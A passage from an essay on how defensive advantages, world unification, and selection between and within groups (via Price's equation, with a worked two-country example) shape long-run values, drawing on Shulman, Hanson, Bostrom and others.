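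A strong defensive advantage would supply the secure property that Shulman's argument needs, even without a world authority.

A larger defensive advantage could protect a slow-growing group for longer. If attackers must spend k times as much as defenders, a group can hold out against everyone else combined while its share of the world's resources is above 1/(1 + k). With an advantage of 10 to 1, the minimum share is about 9 per cent. A group that started with 10 per cent would fall below that in less than four years if everyone else's resources grew 3 percentage points a year faster. With an advantage of 100 to 1, the minimum would be about 1 per cent, and the same group would take 80 years to reach it.

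So unless the advantage is overwhelming, a slow group also needs its rivals to stop growing. They might stop once there is no unclaimed land or stars left to settle. A group that had kept its share above the limit until then could survive indefinitely.

Space may eventually give defenders an overwhelming advantage. In the very distant future, cosmic expansion will isolate each group of galaxies from the rest, as Toby Ord described in a 2021 paper. A lineage that held one group would then be completely safe from lineages in the others, however fast they had grown, even without a treaty or an army.

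That protection would come far too late to help anyone the Locusts had already displaced. It would lock in the borders that existed at the time, much as a late world government would lock in the balance of power. It would protect a cruel lineage as well as a kind one, and it could not stop competition within each group of galaxies.

Carlsmith is wary of confident claims that defence will be easier than attack in space, since nobody has fought a war there. A civilisation that gave up competing because it had unified its own planet might also meet one that was still competing. Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden with observing that the same challenges return whenever civilisations from different planets meet.

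### Selection between groups and within them

Unification ends one kind of selection completely and leaves another running. An equation that the scientist George Price published in the 1970s makes it possible to separate them. For a trait that some members of each group have, it can take this form:

Change in the trait's overall share = Cov(w, z) / W + Average(w × d) / W

Here z is the share of a group's members who have the trait, w is the factor by which the group grows, W is the average of w across groups, and d is the change in the trait's share within a group. Cov(w, z), the covariance, is positive when groups with more of the trait grow faster. The covariance term measures selection between groups, and the rest measures change within them.

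Suppose two countries have 100 people each. In one, 80 per cent of people are willing to make sacrifices for their country, and the population grows by half because the country wins territory. In the other, only 20 per cent are willing, and the population does not grow. Within each country, people who avoid sacrifices do better than those who make them, so the willing share drops by 5 percentage points.

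| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First country | 100 people, 80 per cent willing | 150 people, 75 per cent willing |
| Second country | 100 people, 20 per cent willing | 100 people, 15 per cent willing |
| World | 50 per cent willing | 51 per cent willing |

Selection between countries raises willingness by 6 points and change within them lowers it by 5, so willingness rises by 1 point worldwide even though it falls in each country. Turchin's theory of how war spread cooperative institutions has the same structure.

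If the two countries merge, only one group remains, so the covariance between w and z across groups is exactly zero. Change within the group continues. If willing people keep roughly the same disadvantage as before, their share falls from 51 to 46 per cent in the next period and to about 12 per cent after ten periods. A world state might therefore slowly lose the traits that helped its founders build it.

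*On Evolved Values*, a 2021 post by Hanson, argues that competition can select against helping everyone. Someone who builds a bridge or finds a useful invention may benefit all of civilisation, but if this leaves their own line with fewer descendants than other lines, such behaviour will become rarer. In Price's terms, help that reaches all groups equally raises W without raising the covariance.

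Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of related uploads whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Selection within a group needs differences between its members, so it could not act among exact copies. A unified world run by such a group might therefore keep its founders' habits of cooperation for much longer than one run by humans, at least until the copies began to diverge.

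The equation applies at any level. A world state would still contain provinces, companies, churches and families, and some would grow faster than others through births, migration or imitation. Unification stops selection between sovereign powers, but selection between these smaller groups continues unless the authority forbids it or equalises their growth.

### One culture, with nothing to compare it to

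The within-group part of Price's equation includes every kind of change within groups, such as new fashions, better arguments and the influence of teachers. Hanson's more recent worry is about this part. He argues that for most of history the world had thousands of small cultures, and that famine, disease and war removed many of those whose customs worked badly. Today there are far fewer distinct cultures, most of them are rich and safe, and elites in many countries share much the same norms. Selection between cultures has become weak, while activists and fashions change values faster than before. He calls the result cultural drift and thinks it is likely to move a culture away from the customs that sustain it, because customs can fail in many more ways than they can work.

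His main example is the birth rate, which has fallen below replacement level in most rich countries at nearly the same time. If separate cultures had made separate choices, those with more children would soon have replaced the others. In a merged culture the same mistake can happen everywhere at once. A world government would probably make this more likely by giving everyone the same laws, schools and career incentives.

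Cultural drift is not always a mistake, even if it makes a culture less likely to survive, as Hanson's argument gives reason to expect. The movement to abolish slavery also began as a change within cultures, and few people would give it up even if slave-owning societies had turned out to be better at surviving. Tomasik notes that some people will welcome changes in values as moral progress while others mourn what they have lost.

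An authority could also choose what succeeds, as Bostrom proposed. In the example of the merged countries, a policy that raised the growth of willing people by about 22 per cent relative to everyone else would hold their share at 51 per cent. Lower taxes, better jobs or help with raising children might achieve this. Hanson has sometimes agreed with Bostrom. He wrote to an email list that short of unified control over the universe there was "no such thing as taking over evolution on the long timescale" (Hanson, 2003).

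Choosing well would still be difficult. A subsidy works when a trait is disappearing because its holders have fewer children or copies, but may do little when people are simply changing their minds. It could also reward people for imitating the trait. A bonus for patriotism, for example, might lead many people to display flags but few to volunteer. The officials who set the policy would also share the wider culture, so if that culture drifted, they might change the subsidy too and regard the change as an improvement. To prevent this, the founders would have to stop their successors from changing the rules, perhaps with loyal AI systems, but then those successors couldn't correct a mistake.

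Still, an authority could aim at things that selection would never favour. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet engineers found one, and that natural selection produced wings more than once. But selection did so only because flight helped animals survive and reproduce. If happiness, art or kindness to the weak ever stopped being a competitive advantage, they would persist only where someone was able and willing to protect them.
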